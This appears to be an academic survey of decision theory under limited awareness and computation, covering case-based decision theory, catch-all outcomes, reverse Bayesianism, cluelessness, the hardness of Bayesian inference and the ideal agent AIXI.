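### Choosing by past cases

Gilboa and Schmeidler (1995), in *Case-Based Decision Theory*, do without states and probabilities altogether. Their agent remembers cases, each of which consists of a past problem q, the act she chose and the result r. When she faces a new problem p, she gives each act a the score

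U(a) = sum over the past cases in which she chose a of s(p, q) × u(r),

where s(p, q) is how similar the old problem is to the new one and u(r) is the utility of the result. Suppose an entrepreneur with a new product can open a shop, sell online or license the design to another firm. She remembers four earlier launches:

| Act | Similarity to the new launch | Utility of the result | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
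| Shop | 0.8 | 5 | 4 |
| Shop | 0.3 | −4 | −1.2 |
| Online | 0.5 | 6 | 3 |
| Online | 0.2 | 2 | 0.4 |

Opening a shop scores 2.8 and selling online scores 3.4, so she sells online. Licensing scores 0 because she has never tried it.

A utility of 0 stands for a result that is just satisfactory, which Gilboa and Schmeidler call the aspiration level. In expected utility theory the zero is arbitrary, but here moving it can change the choice. If the entrepreneur becomes more ambitious and subtracts 5 from every utility, the shop scores −2.7 and selling online −0.1. She now chooses licensing, about which she knows nothing, because the other two options have disappointed her.

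Gilboa and Schmeidler (1997), in *Act similarity in case-based decision theory*, find it implausible that every untried act should score 0. For example, someone who has owned a house in a neighbourhood knows something about the other houses there. In their revised formula, the agent compares combinations of problem and act. Driving on the left in New York, for instance, is similar to driving on the right in London, because both go against the traffic. If licensing the new product has a similarity of 0.3 to the first online launch and 0.1 to the second, it scores 0.3 × 6 + 0.1 × 2 = 2 at the original aspiration level.

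Past results can reflect causes the agent never thought of, which is an advantage in a large world. A cook who once fell ill after using eggs from a certain farm will count that against using them again, even if she has never heard of bacteria. But if nobody has fallen ill yet, she has no bad result to count against the eggs.

She also needs numbers for similarity. Gilboa and Schmeidler show how to derive them from her preferences between acts, but they assume that she has such preferences for every possible history of results. This is a demanding assumption, as it was in Savage's theorem. Their main axiom requires that if she prefers one act to another given each of two sets of results, she must also prefer it given the two sets combined. Gilboa and Schmeidler call this axiom sensible in some cases but do not claim that rationality requires it.

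### The Bayesian reply

A defender of expected utility can first reply that these alternatives still need much of the table. Binmore's Martian needs a list of gambles, a partition and a utility for every prize. The entrepreneur needs a list of acts, utilities for past results and a similarity for every case. Neither method would reveal an act or a danger that the person had failed to consider and never experienced. So the difficulty of listing everything is not in itself a reason to change the decision rule.

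Giving up Savage's postulates also has drawbacks. Suppose the Martian can accept or refuse each of two bets. The first gains her 15 units of utility if the ball lands on odd and loses her 10 if it lands on even, and the second does the reverse. If she judges each bet by its worst case, she refuses both, although together they would have gained her 5 units for certain. Anyone with a single probability for odd would accept at least one, because the first is favourable if that probability is above 40% and the second if it is below 60%. Adam Elga argues that only agents with precise probabilities choose well in such sequences, but Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, disputes that Elga has established this. Binmore's rule passes this test, since it values each bet at 2.5 units. Gilboa and colleagues also admit that the worst-case rule violates a postulate they find "eminently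 rational", and that relying on defaults can excuse a bias towards the status quo.

The Bayesian can also drop the assumption of a complete table. Hammond (2026), in *Bounded Rationality with Subjective Evaluations in Enlivened but Truncated Decision Trees*, considers an agent whose choices may open up possibilities that she could not have described beforehand. The agent draws a decision tree of choices and events as far ahead as she can, and wherever the tree stops, she enters a number for how good she expects the rest to be. Chess programs do something similar when they cannot follow a line of play to the end of the game. The agent maximises expected utility on this unfinished tree, takes the first step, and extends the tree before choosing again.

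These end-point numbers let her allow for the unknown without describing it, but she still has to estimate them. A chess program can check its estimates against thousands of finished games, but an entrepreneur may have no comparable record. Hammond acknowledges that an agent who follows the procedure but leaves out important possibilities can still meet with disaster.

An agent who is unsure of a probability can try several values, as the cook did with the harm from illness. In one of Hammond's examples, a village is considering whether to deepen its well, which might lower the water table under neighbouring villages. Suppose deepening is worth 10 if the neighbours keep their water and −20 if they lose it. If p is the probability that they lose it, the expected utility of deepening is 10 − 30p, so deepening is better than doing nothing when p is below one third. If the villagers' estimates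 of p range from 5% to 15%, they can go ahead without agreeing on a figure. If the estimates range from 20% to 50%, they have a reason to pay for a groundwater survey.

Some evidence also suggests that good methods of learning lead back to expected utility. In *Case-Based Optimization*, Gilboa and Schmeidler (1993) prove that case-based agents who adjust their aspirations in a suitably realistic and ambitious way will learn to maximise expected utility if they face the same problem often enough. The official with the vaccine and the entrepreneur will not face their problems often enough to learn this way.

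Leung (2026), in *Learning in a Small/Big World*, studies a learner who must guess which of N states is true but has only M memory states for storing a belief. When N is small compared with M, the learner's guesses almost always match those of a perfect Bayesian. When N is relatively large, the learner may do best to ignore some states completely. For example, a team member might never consider that his own ability is low and learn only about his teammate's. This supports the sceptics' claim that a limited agent should not always try to imitate an ideal one. But Leung's model includes a complete list of states and the correct probability of each signal, so it is a small world in Drechsler's sense.

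The Bayesian reply deals well with ambiguity, at least when the same act is best under all the plausible probabilities. It also undermines any suggestion that the sceptics have found a rule that needs no specification. Binmore could accept both points. He does not object to Bayesian statistics when the initial probabilities have worked well in similar problems, or to Bayesian decision theory in games, where the rules define a small world.

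The reply does not show that an agent who cannot finish checking her judgements is irrational if she violates Savage's postulates. It also does not make an incomplete list of states safe to rely on. If the villagers had never thought of their neighbours' water, digging might have come out best in every version of the calculation.

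## Can outcomes nobody has thought of be allowed for?

The villagers who never thought of their neighbours' water could still have added a cell to their table for "something else". This catch-all covers every possibility not on the list, so it makes any list complete. If the villagers can give it a sensible probability and utility, they can follow Savage even in a world too large to survey. Otherwise the sceptics are right, because the table covers every possibility but lacks the numbers the villagers need to use it.

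### What to write in the cell

Suppose the villagers think deepening the well is worth 10 if everything goes as they foresee, and doing nothing is worth 0. They add a catch-all outcome to deepening, to cover anything they haven't thought of. The table shows the expected utility of deepening for different probabilities and utilities of the catch-all.

| Probability of "something else" | Utility −5 | Utility −20 | Utility −100 |
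|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9.25 | 8.5 | 4.5 |
| 10% | 8.5 | 7 | −1 |
| 40% | 4 | −2 | −34 |

Adding the cell therefore doesn't help the villagers decide until they have numbers for it. Not digging can also bring surprises, such as a drought that leaves the old well short of water, so it needs a catch-all too. If "something else" had the same probability and the same utility under both options, it could never change which option ranked higher. The villagers therefore need to know how the unforeseen results of digging compare with those of not digging.

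Many philosophers think we can't assign a probability to an outcome nobody has thought of. De Canson's *The Nature of Awareness Growth* traces their argument to Wesley Salmon. A physicist can judge a theory by asking how likely the evidence would be if the theory were true. She can't ask this about "some theory nobody has formulated", because it makes no predictions.

De Canson replies that we can know useful things about a possibility without being able to describe it. Someone who receives a wrapped book may think only of novels and poetry, but if the giver loves experimental literature, the book is probably something else. A physicist who knows how many successful theories later failed has reason to expect current ones to fail too. De Canson adds that listed possibilities can be just as hard to judge. Someone with no training in physics can't judge the probability of supersymmetry any better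 than that of "neither of the theories I have heard of".

This reply seems right about probability. If 3 of the last 20 wells in the district ran into unforeseen trouble, 15% is a reasonable first estimate for the next one. Steele and Stefánsson (2021), in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, worry instead that the cell may not be well defined. "Everything else" means everything apart from the listed items, and an agent who can't articulate the full range of possibilities may not know what "everything" covers. They concede that people can have beliefs about vague propositions, including some that look like catch-alls, but deny that anyone has shown that a rational agent must have a catch-all.

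The utility is harder to estimate because it is an average over outcomes nobody has conceived, weighted by how likely each one is. Jeffrey's theory lets an agent value a coarse proposition without dividing it up, but that helps only if she has some judgement about the whole. A record of past surprises is also a weaker guide to the utility than to the probability. A fairly short record can show how often surprises happen, but the average loss may depend almost entirely on one that hasn't happened yet. If 19 past surprises each lowered utility by 5 units and one lowered it by 1,000, the average loss is 54.75, but anyone who worked it out before the largest loss happened would have got 5.

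A catch-all state or outcome also doesn't add missing acts to the decision problem. If nobody has thought of piping water from the river, assigning a probability of 15% to "something else" won't make it one of the options.

### Splitting a possibility and adding one

If a catch-all can't cover everything, perhaps the agent can do without one and revise her table when a new possibility occurs to her. Steele and Stefánsson distinguish two ways this can happen, which they call refinement and expansion. Suppose you think the local cinema might be showing a French or a German film, and that either might be a thriller or a comedy, which gives four possibilities. If you then realise that the language might be easy or difficult, each possibility splits in two and you have eight. This is refinement. If you realise instead that the film might be a drama, you keep the original four and add a French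 drama and a German drama. This is expansion.

Both kinds can come from discovering new acts or outcomes. In *Reverse Bayesianism*, Karni and Vierø (2010) define each state by the outcome that every act would lead to, as the vaccine official could. Two acts and two outcomes give four states. Discovering a third outcome adds five more. Discovering a third act instead splits each of the original four in two, according to which outcome the new act would lead to.

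Karni and Vierø give historical examples of three kinds of discovery. Columbus could have considered drowning, turning back or reaching India, but finding a new continent was a new outcome that he could not have considered. The invention of option trading gave investors new acts that led to familiar gains and losses. In other cases, people knew of both the act and the outcome but thought that one could not lead to the other. For example, French doctors in Panama stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants away. The mosquitoes that carry yellow fever bred in the bowls, so the precaution helped to spread the disease.

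If you use a catch-all, expansion is also a kind of refinement. The drama was always part of "something else", and you have now named it. De Canson prefers this description because it leaves ordinary Bayesian theory intact. It also means that you must already have given the catch-all some probability, because the drama's probability comes out of it.

### Keeping the old ratios

Karni and Vierø's rule for revising probabilities keeps the ratios between the old ones the same. Suppose a villager gives a wet year a probability of 0.6 and a dry year 0.4, then learns that a new dam upstream might cut off the river. If she gives this new state 0.1, the old states share the remaining 0.9 in the same proportions as before, so a wet year gets 0.54 and a dry year 0.36.

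The name "reverse Bayesianism" comes from running Bayes' rule backwards. If she later learns that nobody will build the dam, Bayes' rule removes the state in which it is built and divides the other probabilities by 0.9, which returns them to 0.6 and 0.4. Reverse Bayesianism also preserves a state's total probability when the state is split. If she divides wet years into those with floods and those without, the two probabilities must still add up to 0.6.

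The argument for the rule is that hearing about a dam gives her no reason to change her mind about rainfall. Karni and Vierø derive the rule from axioms about choice. Roughly, if two acts differ only in the old states, her preference between them should stay the same after the discovery.

The rule doesn't determine the dam's probability of 0.1. A probability of 0.001, leaving about 0.599 and 0.400, would also satisfy it, as would 0.9, leaving 0.06 and 0.04. She also can't use the rule until she hears of the dam. Karni and Vierø (2016) later considered people who expect to discover things they can't yet imagine. Their axioms yield a probability of making such a discovery and a utility for outcomes that nobody can describe and that may not exist. As with Savage's theorem, these numbers represent the person's choices, but they don't show how much she should fear the unknown.

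### Dietrich's rules for utilities and probabilities

Karni and Vierø leave utilities alone. Dietrich (2018), in *Savage's Theorem under changing awareness*, allows both the states and the outcomes to change, by splitting, merging, appearing or dropping out. He proves that an agent whose preferences satisfy six axioms modelled on Savage's maximises expected utility at every level of awareness, and changes her numbers according to three rules:

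- The utilities of outcomes that stay on the list may change only by a new choice of zero and unit, so the relative sizes of the gaps between them are preserved.
- The probabilities of events that stay on the list change in proportion, as in reverse Bayesianism.
- Enough probabilities never change at all, namely those the agent treats as objective risks, such as the results of coin tosses.

If awareness never changes, the axioms reduce to Savage's and the result is his theorem. Dietrich also relaxes Savage's demand for infinitely many states. The agent can have a short list of states as long as she could divide them further when needed, for example by including the outcomes of three die rolls, which split each state into 216.

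A change of zero and unit never affects a choice by itself, but in general no single scale works for every list. Suppose a cook choosing between nothing, toast and an omelette for breakfast thinks the omelette's advantage over nothing is twice that of toast. When the list is nothing, toast and a restaurant meal, she thinks the restaurant's advantage is four times that of toast. On a fixed scale, the restaurant's advantage would then be twice the omelette's, but when she considers nothing, an omelette and a restaurant meal, she puts it at three times. She still obeys the first rule, because any two of these lists share only two outcomes, which leaves a single gap and nothing to compare it with. How much better one outcome is than another can therefore depend on what else she is considering.

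The rules barely constrain the values of new entries. The first applies only to outcomes that survive, so it doesn't determine how bad a newly discovered illness is. It also doesn't require the value of a coarse outcome to lie between the values of its parts. An agent could value "rich" more than she would later value either "very rich" or "moderately rich". Dietrich describes a stricter agent for whom the coarse value is always the average of the finer ones, which is Jeffrey's rule applied across levels of awareness. He finds it hard to imagine how anyone could calculate that average without having the finer outcomes in mind.

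### When a new thought changes the old odds

Steele and Stefánsson argue that even the rule about ratios fails in ordinary cases. Suppose your partner says she has to work late, and you see her entering your best friend's house. You think an affair is four times as likely as an innocent friendship. Another friend then suggests that they might be planning a surprise party for your birthday, which hadn't occurred to you. You might now reasonably think an affair is less likely than an innocent friendship, but reverse Bayesianism would keep the ratio at four to one.

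Refinement can have the same effect. In the cinema example, you realise that films differ in how difficult their language is, and remember that the owner has simple tastes. You now expect a film with easy language, which you associate with thrillers, so a thriller becomes more likely relative to a comedy.

A defender of the rule can say that "they are having an affair" means something different once you have thought of the party, so the probability of the old proposition never changed. Steele and Stefánsson reply that this saves the rule but makes it uninteresting, because it would then rarely apply to any belief a person recognises as the same. Another defence divides the change into two steps. First you make room for the party and keep the old probability ratios, and then you revise them as you would after learning something. Steele and Stefánsson object that nothing happens between the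 two steps for you to learn from. Also, if the second step can alter the ratios in any way, the rule no longer restricts which probabilities you end up with.

They also consider a rule that keeps only the probabilities conditional on the old list being complete. The villager, for example, would still give a wet year 0.6 on the assumption that there is no dam. For refinement, this rule is the same as reverse Bayesianism, so the thriller is a counterexample to it too. They leave open whether the rule holds for expansion.

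In *Awareness Growth and Dispositional Attitudes*, Mahtani (2021) gives two cases that start with the same probabilities but call for different revisions. In the first, you are staying with Bob, who rents a room from a landlord living in the same flat. You hear singing in the shower and give a probability of 0.5 to the singer being Bob and 0.5 to it being the landlord. Then it occurs to you that there might be another tenant. In the second, someone is about to toss a fair coin, and you think the tails side always shows a lion. Then you learn that some of these coins show Stonehenge instead. The new probabilities below are illustrative.

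| Possibility | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Landlord is singing | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Bob is singing | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Another tenant is singing | not considered | 0.2 |
| Coin lands heads | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Coin lands tails and shows a lion | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Coin lands tails and shows Stonehenge | not considered | 0.1 |

In the flat example, the landlord and Bob stay equally likely, and the probability of "a tenant is singing" rises from 0.5 to 0.6. In the coin example, heads and tails stay equally likely, and only the lion loses probability. If every ratio between the old probabilities had to stay fixed, the new possibilities would get no probability. "Bob" and "a tenant" both started at 0.5, so they would have to stay equal, which would leave no probability for another tenant.

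Mahtani also tests a restricted rule from an earlier version of Steele and Stefánsson's work. The rule keeps the ratio between two probabilities only where the new possibility has no bearing on it. It gives a sensible answer in the flat example. But it requires heads and the lion to stay equally probable, so if Stonehenge gets 0.1, heads and the lion get 0.45 each, and a fair coin becomes more likely to land tails than heads.

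Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, replies that such cases combine two tasks. The agent must first work out how her possibilities have changed, and then extend her probabilities to the new ones. A rule like reverse Bayesianism belongs to the second task, and we can't state it properly without a theory of the first. This reply may save a version of the rule, but the first task requires knowledge of flats and coins, which the old probabilities don't contain.

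Mahtani's own explanation is more encouraging for anyone who wants to use a catch-all. You would be only mildly surprised to discover another tenant in Bob's flat if you had never visited before and it looked communal, but astonished if you had stayed there often and nobody had ever mentioned one. The possibility hadn't crossed your mind in either case, yet your reactions differ, so you must already have had some attitude towards it. A person might be able to consult such attitudes by asking how surprised she would be if her list turned out to be incomplete. However, Mahtani does not extend this account to radically new concepts, where a catch-all is most needed.

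### How people fill in "something else"

Experiments suggest that people make the catch-all too small. In *Fault Trees* (1978), Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein gave people a diagram of reasons a car might fail to start and asked them to estimate the share of failures due to each branch. The full diagram had six named branches, such as the battery and the fuel system, and a seventh for "all other problems". Other groups saw a diagram with three of the named branches removed. "All other problems" should then have absorbed the share of the missing branches, but people gave it too little.

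| | First short diagram | Second short diagram |
|---|---|---|
| Missing branches | starting system, ignition, vandalism | battery, fuel system, other engine problems |
| Share that "all other problems" should have had, going by the full diagram | 46.8% | 61.1% |
| Share it received | 14.0% | 22.7% |

People assigned most of the missing probability to the branches they could still see. Experienced mechanics made the same kind of mistake, although they surely knew about ignition systems.

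This may happen partly because people start by giving each possibility on the list an equal share of the probability. Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, ran five studies in which different lists covered the same range of possibilities. The stated probabilities leaned towards an equal division among the items listed. Suppose someone thinks an event has a 10% chance, but gives a quarter of the weight to an equal share. If the list has two items she will say 20%, and if it has five she will say 12.5%. Fox and Clemen found that people who knew more about the subject showed less of this bias, but experts in decision analysis still showed some.

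Equal division can't fully explain the car results. With seven branches, it gives "all other problems" and any three other branches a combined 57%. With four branches, it gives "all other problems" 25%. People who knew nothing about cars and divided equally would therefore have shown a drop of 32 percentage points. The actual drops were 33 and 38 points, but these people clearly did not divide equally. Some of them probably didn't think of the missing causes, or interpreted the remaining labels more broadly.

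Dietrich gives an example of the opposite error, in which someone gives a vague possibility too much probability. He may think it unlikely that country A will attack country B, and unlikely that B will attack A, yet think a war between them likely because he hasn't considered how it would start. People can give too much probability to a possibility with a vivid label, such as "war", and too little to "all other problems", which brings nothing to mind.

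People also leave out things they care about. In *Generating Objectives* (2008), Bond, Carlson and Keeney asked people to list their objectives for an important decision, such as a business student's choice of summer internship. The participants then saw a longer list and marked everything on it that mattered to them. They had missed nearly half of the objectives they later marked, and rated the missed ones almost as important as those they had thought of themselves. Seeing an item on a list may make it seem relevant, so the true figure could be lower. A "something else" cell can cover a missing cause but not a missing objective, which changes the utility of every outcome on the list.

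In all these experiments, the researchers could measure what was missing because it consisted of things the participants could recognise once someone mentioned them. For possibilities nobody knows about, there is no full diagram to compare with. Even so, a person who has put 10% in the catch-all should ask colleagues for more causes and objectives before relying on that figure, and should probably raise it if the colleagues easily think of some.

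### Whether unknown effects cancel

A catch-all affects a choice only to the extent that it differs between acts, so perhaps the villagers don't need to fill it in. If they have no reason to think unforeseen effects favour digging over not digging, they can treat the two catch-alls as equal and base their decision on what they can foresee.

*The Cluelessness Objection* (Chappell, 2023) discusses this reply as it applies to ethical theories that judge acts by all their consequences. The philosopher James Lenman argued that we have no idea what those consequences will be. A doctor who saved a pregnant woman centuries ago may have saved an ancestor of Hitler. Even driving across town delays other people by a few seconds, which can change when couples conceive, and so which people exist in later centuries.

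Hilary Greaves answers that effects like these do cancel in expectation. Driving today might lead to the birth of a dictator in a thousand years, but so might staying at home, and nothing we know makes one more likely to do so than the other. If each has the same tiny probability of causing the same enormous harm, the difference in expected harm is zero.

Greaves recognises that this doesn't cover cases of what she calls complex cluelessness. For example, preventing child deaths from malaria may lastingly increase the population. There are reasons to think that would be good and reasons to think it would be bad, and it isn't clear how to weigh them. The effect is systematic, and being unsure whether it is good or bad is not the same as knowing that the two are equally likely.

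In essays from 2025, Anthony DiGiovanni argues that unawareness creates a more serious form of this problem. He considers people who want to do the most good overall, counting everyone affected, however far away or far in the future. Most effects of their acts will be ones they have never conceived of, or have conceived of only vaguely. He argues that their evidence doesn't support any one number for the total value of these effects, so they should use a range. Suppose the foreseeable benefit of one act over another is 1 unit, and the unforeseen effects could reasonably be worth anything from −50 to +50. The difference between the acts is then between −49 and +51, which leaves them incomparable, like the two cancer treatments for the undecided patient. Another unit of foreseeable benefit would still leave them incomparable, since the difference would then be between −48 and +52.

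Chappell's reply doesn't assume that unknown good and bad effects are equally likely. He argues that effects we know nothing about give us no reason to choose either way, so they don't count against the reasons we can see. If we estimate that saving a child has an expected value of one life saved, a sceptic must show that another estimate is better. Chappell adds that a known benefit is no smaller in absolute terms, however large the unknown effects are. He also notes that using ranges may imply that we have as much reason to support a "For Malaria Foundation" as the Against Malaria Foundation, which suggests the ranges may have been unreasonable.

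That implication is hard to accept, and it is the best reason to doubt DiGiovanni's conclusion. But Chappell's argument about burden of proof doesn't refute that conclusion. DiGiovanni denies that the evidence supports any single number, rather than proposing a better one than +1, and treating the unforeseen effects as worth nothing on balance is also an estimate. They disagree about whether someone with no idea what a total is should use a precise best guess or a range.

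For smaller decisions, whether unforeseen outcomes cancel out depends on how people drew up the list of outcomes. Cancellation is plausible for the effects of a few seconds' delay in traffic, because nobody selected them. A village committee that wants a deeper well will probably have thought of more benefits than harms. The outcomes it missed will then be harmful on balance, so the two catch-alls won't cancel.

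### What a record of surprises could settle

Whether a catch-all is good enough in a given field is partly an empirical question. Researchers could collect past analyses of, say, wells or vaccines, and compare the probability that analysts gave to "something else" with how often an outcome not on their list occurred. If unlisted outcomes occurred in 30% of the cases where analysts had given them 10%, analysts in that field should roughly triple their catch-all probabilities.

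How often the surprises would have changed the recommendation matters more. To find out, researchers would add each surprise to the original table, with the probability it deserved at the time, and recalculate. They should not use hindsight, because a village can choose well and still be unlucky. Someone who hadn't seen the outcome could estimate the probability from earlier evidence. If the recommendation changed in 1 case out of 100, the original lists were good enough for most purposes. If it changed in 30, the researchers could check whether a larger catch-all would have prevented the mistakes, or whether a cautious default would have done better than either.

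The same record would test whether unforeseen effects cancel out. If they do, the surprises should make the chosen acts look better about as often as worse, and by similar amounts. If the surprises usually make the acts look worse, analysts can subtract the average shortfall from the estimated value of future projects of the same kind.

Rare disasters limit what we can learn from such a record. If 1 decision in 200 brings a surprise large enough to outweigh all the others, a record of 50 decisions has about a 78% chance of containing none. The effects of an act over the next thousand years will not appear in any record, so DiGiovanni's problem would remain even if catch-alls worked well for decisions about wells and vaccines.

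## Can the calculation, or an approximation to it, be carried out?

Suppose the villagers have listed everything that could matter to their well, and know every probability and utility exactly. They still have to work out the expected utility of each act. If the result depends on thirty yes-or-no features, such as whether the spring is dry and whether a neighbour's pump works, there are 2^30 states, or about 1.07 billion. A computer that evaluates a million states a second would need 18 minutes for each act. With sixty features it would need about 36,500 years.

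The villagers can shorten the list of probabilities with a Bayesian network, a diagram with arrows from each feature to those it directly influences, and a table of probabilities for each feature given the features that directly influence it. If each of the thirty features has at most three direct influences, each table needs at most eight entries, so at most 240 numbers fix the probabilities of all 1.07 billion states. Even with this shorter list, the villagers may have to add up a great many combinations of features to find the chance that the neighbours lose their water after a dry spring.

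### Calculating probabilities

Computer scientists call a method fast if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for it would also give a fast method for every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Most experts think no such method exists, a conjecture known as P ≠ NP. *Computationally Tractable Choice* (Camara, 2021) cites a 2018 poll in which 88% of theoretical computer scientists said they believed it.

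Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that calculating probabilities exactly in a Bayesian network is NP-hard. It is hard because a network can encode a logical formula. Each of the formula's n true-or-false variables is represented by a fair coin flip, and another node is true exactly when the flips satisfy the formula. The probability that this node is true is the number of solutions divided by 2^n, so calculating it would show whether the formula has a solution. Determining whether a formula has a solution is a standard NP-hard problem.

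Kwisthout (2016) explains in *The Parameterized Complexity of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Networks* that whether an approximate answer is easier to get depends on the kind of error allowed. An answer within a factor of two of the true probability is no easier in general, because only zero is within a factor of two of zero, so the answer would still show whether the puzzle has a solution. An answer within one percentage point is easy to get if the villagers haven't observed anything yet. They can simulate the network 50,000 times and count how often the event happens. This gives them that accuracy with at least 95% confidence, however many features there are.

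Observations make this harder. In 1993, Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved that if P ≠ NP, no fast method for estimating the probability of an event given some evidence can guarantee an error below 0.5, which is no better than always answering "50%". The result holds even with a single observed feature and at most three direct influences on each feature. Simulation can fail here because the villagers have to discard every run that doesn't match what they observed. If the chance of observing their evidence were one in a million, they would need about 50 billion runs to keep 50,000.

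Some restrictions make the problem manageable. If the features form a chain, in which rainfall affects the river, the river affects the water table, and so on, the villagers can calculate one link at a time. Thirty yes-or-no features then take 29 short steps. More generally, exact calculation is fast if each feature has few possible values and the network has a small tree-width. Tree-width is, roughly, how far the network is from a simple branching tree. A small tree-width is also necessary for a general guarantee of speed, assuming a conjecture somewhat stronger than P ≠ NP.

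Other restrictions make approximation easier. Dagum and Luby (1997) note in *An Optimal Approximation Algorithm for Bayesian-Inference* that the hardness result applies to networks whose tables may contain probabilities arbitrarily close to 0. They found a fast sampling method for networks with few observations in which each feature's probabilities vary only within a limit. But an agent can't always check such conditions beforehand. Kwisthout points out that calculating a network's dependence value, one measure of its difficulty, normally requires the probabilities one is trying to estimate.

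### Why settling for a rough answer isn't enough

Programs that estimate probabilities in large networks can often work well without contradicting these theorems, which concern methods that must work on all inputs. Kwisthout, Wareham and van Rooij explain in *Bayesian Intractability is not an Ailment that Approximation Can Cure* that such programs are fast and accurate only on some inputs. They were replying to cognitive scientists who model the mind as a Bayesian reasoner and say that it handles hard calculations by approximating them.

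Kwisthout and colleagues give the example of finding the most probable explanation of some observations. This is NP-hard, and so is finding an explanation that is nearly as probable as the best one, or one whose probability is at least some fixed figure, whichever figure between 0 and 1 one picks. The problem becomes manageable under a restriction on the inputs, such as a small tree-width, but then one can often calculate the exact answer too. They therefore ask modellers to state which restriction they rely on.

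This seems right. It refutes the general claim that any agent could get close to maximising expected utility by accepting a small error, though the villagers can still use a program that has worked well on similar networks.

Planning several steps ahead raises the same difficulty. *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (Ortega, Braun and colleagues, 2015) notes that efficient methods can find the best plan for an agent that can see the current state and knows how likely each act is to lead to each new state. No efficient method is known for finding the exact best plan if the agent can see only part of the state or has to learn the effects of its acts as it goes.

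The guaranteed maximum error of an approximation can also be too large for the decision at hand. For the cook who would lose 3,000 units of utility from an illness, an error of one percentage point in the probability of illness changes the expected utility by 30 units, while all the outcomes in the original omelette table lie within 10 units of each other.

### What a fast maximiser can prefer

Camara asks which utility functions an agent could maximise quickly. The paper considers someone who makes many decisions at once, such as an investor choosing among dozens of assets. For each decision, she picks one lottery from a short menu. With two lotteries for each of thirty decisions, she again faces about 1.07 billion combinations. The first theorem makes four assumptions:

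- Her choices exactly maximise the expected value of some continuous utility function, both on all menus of this kind and on all menus with just two lotteries.
- An algorithm could make her choices in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of the menu's description.
- Swapping the results of two decisions makes no difference to her, as when she doesn't care which asset a dollar came from.
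- P ≠ NP.

It follows that her utility must be a sum of separate utilities, one for each decision. She can then make each decision without considering the others, which economists call narrow choice bracketing. The theorem rules out many ordinary preferences. For example, if the investor cares only about her total income, she must be indifferent to risk, because if she disliked risk, the value of one asset would depend on what the others paid.

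The proof shows that a fast maximiser with any other preferences of this symmetrical kind could also solve hard logic puzzles. Suppose a woman can eat only one piece of fruit before the rest spoils, so one piece is worth 1 and further pieces add nothing. The puzzle is to satisfy as many as possible of a list of conditions such as "A is true or B is false", which is NP-hard. A wheel of fortune has one equal sector for each condition, and for each variable she chooses between two lotteries. The "true" lottery gives her a piece of fruit in every sector whose condition holds if the variable is true, and the "false" lottery does the same if it is false. She gets fruit in exactly those sectors whose conditions her choices satisfy, so the combination with the highest expected utility satisfies the most conditions.

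Without the assumption about swapping, some decisions can affect each other. Suppose a person's need for each of 29 products, such as snow boots and swimsuits, depends on which of two cities she lives in, but not on the other products. She can plan her purchases for each city and then choose the city. With two options for each product, she evaluates 116 options (2 cities × 29 products × 2 options) instead of 1.07 billion combinations. Camara's general condition, Hadwiger separability, allows limited interaction of this kind. The proof for this condition relies on a stronger conjecture, that standard logic puzzles take roughly exponential time even if the solver gets some help prepared in advance for each size of puzzle.

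Camara's last theorem concerns agents whose true objective doesn't meet this condition. It assumes a conjecture between the other two in strength, and shows that for many such objectives, a fast agent that exactly maximises some continuous utility function can't guarantee itself any fixed fraction of the best possible payoff, however small. Some fast methods guarantee at least half of that payoff, but their choices don't maximise any continuous utility function. In the fruit example, she could choose one lottery at a time, always taking the one that adds most to those she already has. An agent with limited time may therefore serve its own objective better by violating the axioms of expected utility than by obeying them.

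Many people object that theorems like these concern only the worst cases. If an algorithm takes a minute on 99% of menus and a year on the rest, a sensible agent would stop it after a minute and pick something reasonable. Camara, in *Tractable Choice*, agrees that this may be sensible but replies that it isn't rational by the standard definition, which requires the best choice every time. The reply is fair, but it means the theorems still allow an agent to have complicated preferences and maximise them on nearly every menu it meets. They also don't show that any one menu is too hard, because an algorithm could have the answer stored in advance.

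### An ideal agent with unlimited time

Even if real agents can't maximise expected utility, an agent with unlimited computing power might be an ideal for them to aim for. The best-known proposal is AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter defined in 2000. AIXI acts, receives an observation and a numerical reward, and acts again. Before each act, it considers every computer program that would have produced its observations and rewards so far, given its past acts. It gives a program of n bits a weight of 2^−n, so a 10-bit program counts eight times as much as a 13-bit one. It then chooses the act with the highest weighted average of total future reward, assuming it will choose the same way at every later step.

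This seems to solve much of the problem of specification. The list of programs replaces the list of states, the programs' lengths supply the probabilities, and the rewards supply the utilities. Any explanation that some program can produce is already on the list, so AIXI never has to add it later.

No computer can run AIXI. Some programs run forever without producing another observation, and because of the halting problem, no algorithm can always tell which ones. Jan Leike and Hutter proved in 2015 that no algorithm can even produce a series of guesses that always settles on AIXI's choice. An algorithm can do this for an agent that accepts any act within a small margin of the best, but there is no general way to know when the guesses have settled.

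AIXI's choices also depend on the programming language, because the same program can be short in one language and long in another. If translating between two languages takes 100 bits, the weight of an explanation can differ between them by a factor of up to 2^100, or about 10^30. Enough data will outweigh any such factor for an agent that only watches and predicts, but what AIXI observes depends on what it does. Leike and Hutter constructed languages in which very short programs describe worlds where any departure from a certain policy brings zero reward forever. With such a language, AIXI sticks to the policy as long as it expects enough reward from it, so it never discovers that departing would have been harmless. Whoever defines AIXI therefore still makes a judgement about probabilities when choosing the language.

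AIXI's sums are at least finite, because each reward has an upper limit and AIXI counts only a limited number of steps. Without such limits, an expected utility may not exist. Suppose the possible utilities are −2, +4, −8, +16 and so on, with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on. Each product is −1 or +1, and the running total alternates between −1 and 0 forever.

Peter de Blanc proved in 2007 that every act's expected utility is undefined for a broad class of agents. Such an agent gives some probability to every computable hypothesis that fits its data, and these probabilities don't shrink faster than every computable function. The size of its utilities also grows without limit, at least as fast as some unbounded computable function. Expected utility is then undefined because the largest number that programs of a given length can produce grows faster than any computable function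 of that length, so the probabilities can't shrink fast enough to compensate.

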